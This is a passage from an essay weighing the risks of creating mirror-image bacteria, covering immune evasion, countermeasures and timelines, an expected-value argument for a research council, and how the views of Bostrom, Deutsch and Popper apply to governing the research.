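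Finding natural mirror microbes living harmlessly alongside ordinary ones would be reassuring. Imperiale and Casadevall consider this conceivable because biologists cannot grow an estimated 99% of microbes in the laboratory, but nobody has evidence that such microbes exist. The claim about spread would also weaken if biologists found that common natural molecules poison mirror cells. They can investigate this safely by exposing ordinary bacteria to mirror-image molecules, since by symmetry these bacteria face much the same problems as mirror bacteria would in nature.

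### Whether countermeasures would fall short

Some existing antibiotics have no handedness and should still work against mirror bacteria. They might save individual patients, but antibiotics usually need help from the immune system, and doctors often struggle to cure infections in people whose immune systems have failed. Vaccines might also help. Adamala and colleagues were more worried about the world outside hospitals, because nobody could treat all the soil, wild plants and wild animals where mirror bacteria might live.

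This is partly a judgment about scale, like the judgment that removing CFCs from the air would be harder than ceasing to release them. It is well supported for any defence that people would have to apply place by place, but less well supported for one that could spread by itself, such as a predator that eats mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere argue that such a predator could clear some areas but would usually starve before eating every mirror bacterium.

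Nobody can justify the stronger claim that no adequate defence will ever exist, because it depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Research has already begun to produce partial defences. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect mirror organisms by the light they would give off, though early detection would be useful only if people could then act on it. The council can reasonably conclude that present countermeasures would be inadequate and that better ones would have to overcome a very large problem of scale.

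### How many years away they are

Estimates of timing vary widely. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, put it 10 to 30 years away, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* adds a cost estimate of about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult.

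A simple model produces the same range. Suppose five steps remain, researchers must do them in order, and each takes two years if it is easy and ten if it is hard. The total is 10 years if all five are easy and 50 if all are hard. If each step is equally likely to be easy or hard, the average is 30 years, with a 1 in 32 chance of finishing in 10. A discovery that lets researchers skip several steps could bring the total below 10 years.

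Zhu's experience suggests that at least some steps are hard. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, which was a record. But AI systems may help people work faster than they did in the past.

The warning also affects the forecast. Think Global Health reports that the known projects to create mirror life have stopped, so the estimate of 10 to 30 years is how long it would take if people tried. This forecast of pace has the weakest support of the five claims, but it is still useful because it gives funders a reason to act before somebody gets close.

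### What scientific bodies have done

Since the warning, scientists have discussed mirror life at meetings in Paris, Manchester, Washington and elsewhere. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan that covered the possible benefits, technical obstacles and risks. A 2025 conference at Asilomar in California produced a statement on the risks, which nearly 100 people signed. Biologists had met at Asilomar fifty years earlier to discuss the first genetic engineering.

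The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not support attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has taken the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop and is not presented as a consensus. One participant said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking. Others wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the risks. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the charity that requested the workshop, has eleven of the original signatories on its advisory committee, and one of *Microbial Primer*'s two authors works for it. Much of the analysis therefore comes from the same people, which is a reason to value criticism from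 outside the group.

There is more agreement about what to do than about the biology. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, another signatory, as saying that nearly everyone opposes creating mirror life. Imperiale and Casadevall, who did not sign, concluded that the risks currently far outweigh the benefits. Even Zhu, who opposes early restrictions on research, thinks a ban on creating dangerous organisms of either handedness should be uncontroversial. The remaining dispute is mostly about how early to stop the research.

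### How sure the council needs to be

Suppose the research council receives a proposal to make mirror bacteria that would manufacture drugs. The drugs would save a million lives, but chemists could make enough of them in other ways to save 900,000 of those lives. The bacteria would therefore save an extra 100,000. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The project would then cost more lives than it saved, on average, if the chance of catastrophe exceeded

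100,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

A critic of the warning might assign a 20% chance to a broad failure of immunity, 10% to lasting spread if immunity fails, and 50% to inadequate countermeasures if both happen. The chance of catastrophe after an escape would then be 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. If the bacteria have a 5% chance of ever escaping, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000, which is still five times the acceptable level.

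Someone who accepts the warning might give 80%, 70% and 90% instead. This raises the chance of catastrophe after an escape to about 50%, and the total to about 2.5%. These two people disagree by a factor of fifty, yet both should reject the proposal. Neither needs to know whether or when the project would succeed, as with the earlier example of a drug-making microbe.

The numbers are invented, and a critic who gave each of the three claims only a 2% probability would reduce the total to 4 in 10 million and reach the opposite decision. But it's hard to see what evidence would justify such low probabilities, since mirror proteins do evade some immune responses, and invasion is possible under some conditions even in the critics' models. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a laboratory elsewhere would do the work anyway.

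### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and they cannot put a drawn ball back.

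He suggests slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, rather than stopping all research, which he thinks is neither realistic nor desirable. For a world in which almost anyone could cause mass destruction, he also considers much stronger global government and constant surveillance of everyone, but acknowledges that these could lead to tyranny.

He would presumably advise the council not to allow anyone to create mirror bacteria. The case suits his argument unusually well, because biologists can predict a good deal about these bacteria before anyone makes them, and most of the benefits can be obtained in other ways.

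The urn analogy is much less helpful when nobody can describe the ball. As with the laboratory's safety records, a run of harmless draws cannot show whether black balls are absent or just rare, and even if a council knew the rate, it could not work out from that which proposal to refuse. A ball's colour can also depend on which others have already been drawn. A pathogen may be catastrophic before people invent a vaccine and merely unpleasant afterwards, so refusing to draw could leave civilisation without the defence it needs.

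### Deutsch's case for more knowledge

That last point is central to the work of the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge, and that every evil is due to a lack of it. He also argues that people who try to foresee the distant future tend to be too pessimistic, because they can imagine today's dangers growing but cannot predict the discoveries that will deal with them.

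Deutsch therefore rejects the strong precautionary principle, which is to avoid anything not known to be safe. Many past civilisations perished because they did not know how to deal with drought, disease or invaders, and refusing to innovate would not have saved them. A society that stopped creating knowledge would still face natural pandemics, and eventually one might kill everybody.

On this view, the council should fund immunology, detection and research on mirror molecules, and distrust any ban broad enough to hinder them. Deutsch's argument does not require the council to fund the creation of mirror bacteria. Researchers can learn most of what they need for a defence without making the bacteria, and refusing one project with few unique benefits would not stop the growth of knowledge.

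Deutsch's argument is weakest on timing. The laws of nature may allow a perfect defence, but they do not guarantee that anyone will find it soon enough. If mirror bacteria took five years to spread around the world and a defence took fifteen, the defence would arrive ten years late. Relying on defences arriving first means forecasting the pace of discovery, and the unpredictability of knowledge does not support that forecast. New knowledge could just as easily make mirror bacteria simpler to build.

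### Popper's small steps

Popper's advice for acting without foresight was to proceed piecemeal. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he recommends making small adjustments, comparing expected and actual results, and watching for the unwanted consequences that any reform will have. A planner who changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, and so learns little from mistakes.

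For mirror biology, this would mean testing one molecule at a time and reviewing the dangers at each stage. Zhu proposes a similar approach called adaptive governance, in which regulators update the rules as knowledge grows. He suggests a checkpoint when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he thinks there would still be time to introduce restrictions. He compares banning the basic research now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

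Small steps help only if people can correct the mistakes they make along the way. Creating one mirror bacterium in one flask would be a small step, so a planner who judged steps by their size would allow it. But if the bacterium escaped and spread, people would discover the mistake too late to correct it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to adaptive governance, arguing that there are few reliable early warning signs and that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible.

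Popper valued small steps because they allow people to correct errors, so his reasoning favours a ban on the final step. The council can lift a ban next year if new evidence shows that mirror bacteria would be harmless, but it could not recall bacteria that had spread through the soil. A ban can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die while they wait for a drug. That harm should be small in this case, because chemists can still make mirror molecules by other means.

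It is harder to decide where the final step begins. Adamala and colleagues want to prevent people from making certain major components of a mirror cell, while Zhu would wait for his checkpoint. If the council stops the work too early, it loses some useful research but can reverse the decision, whereas stopping too late may leave it only a short time to act. The estimates of how long it would have are the least reliable part of the assessment.
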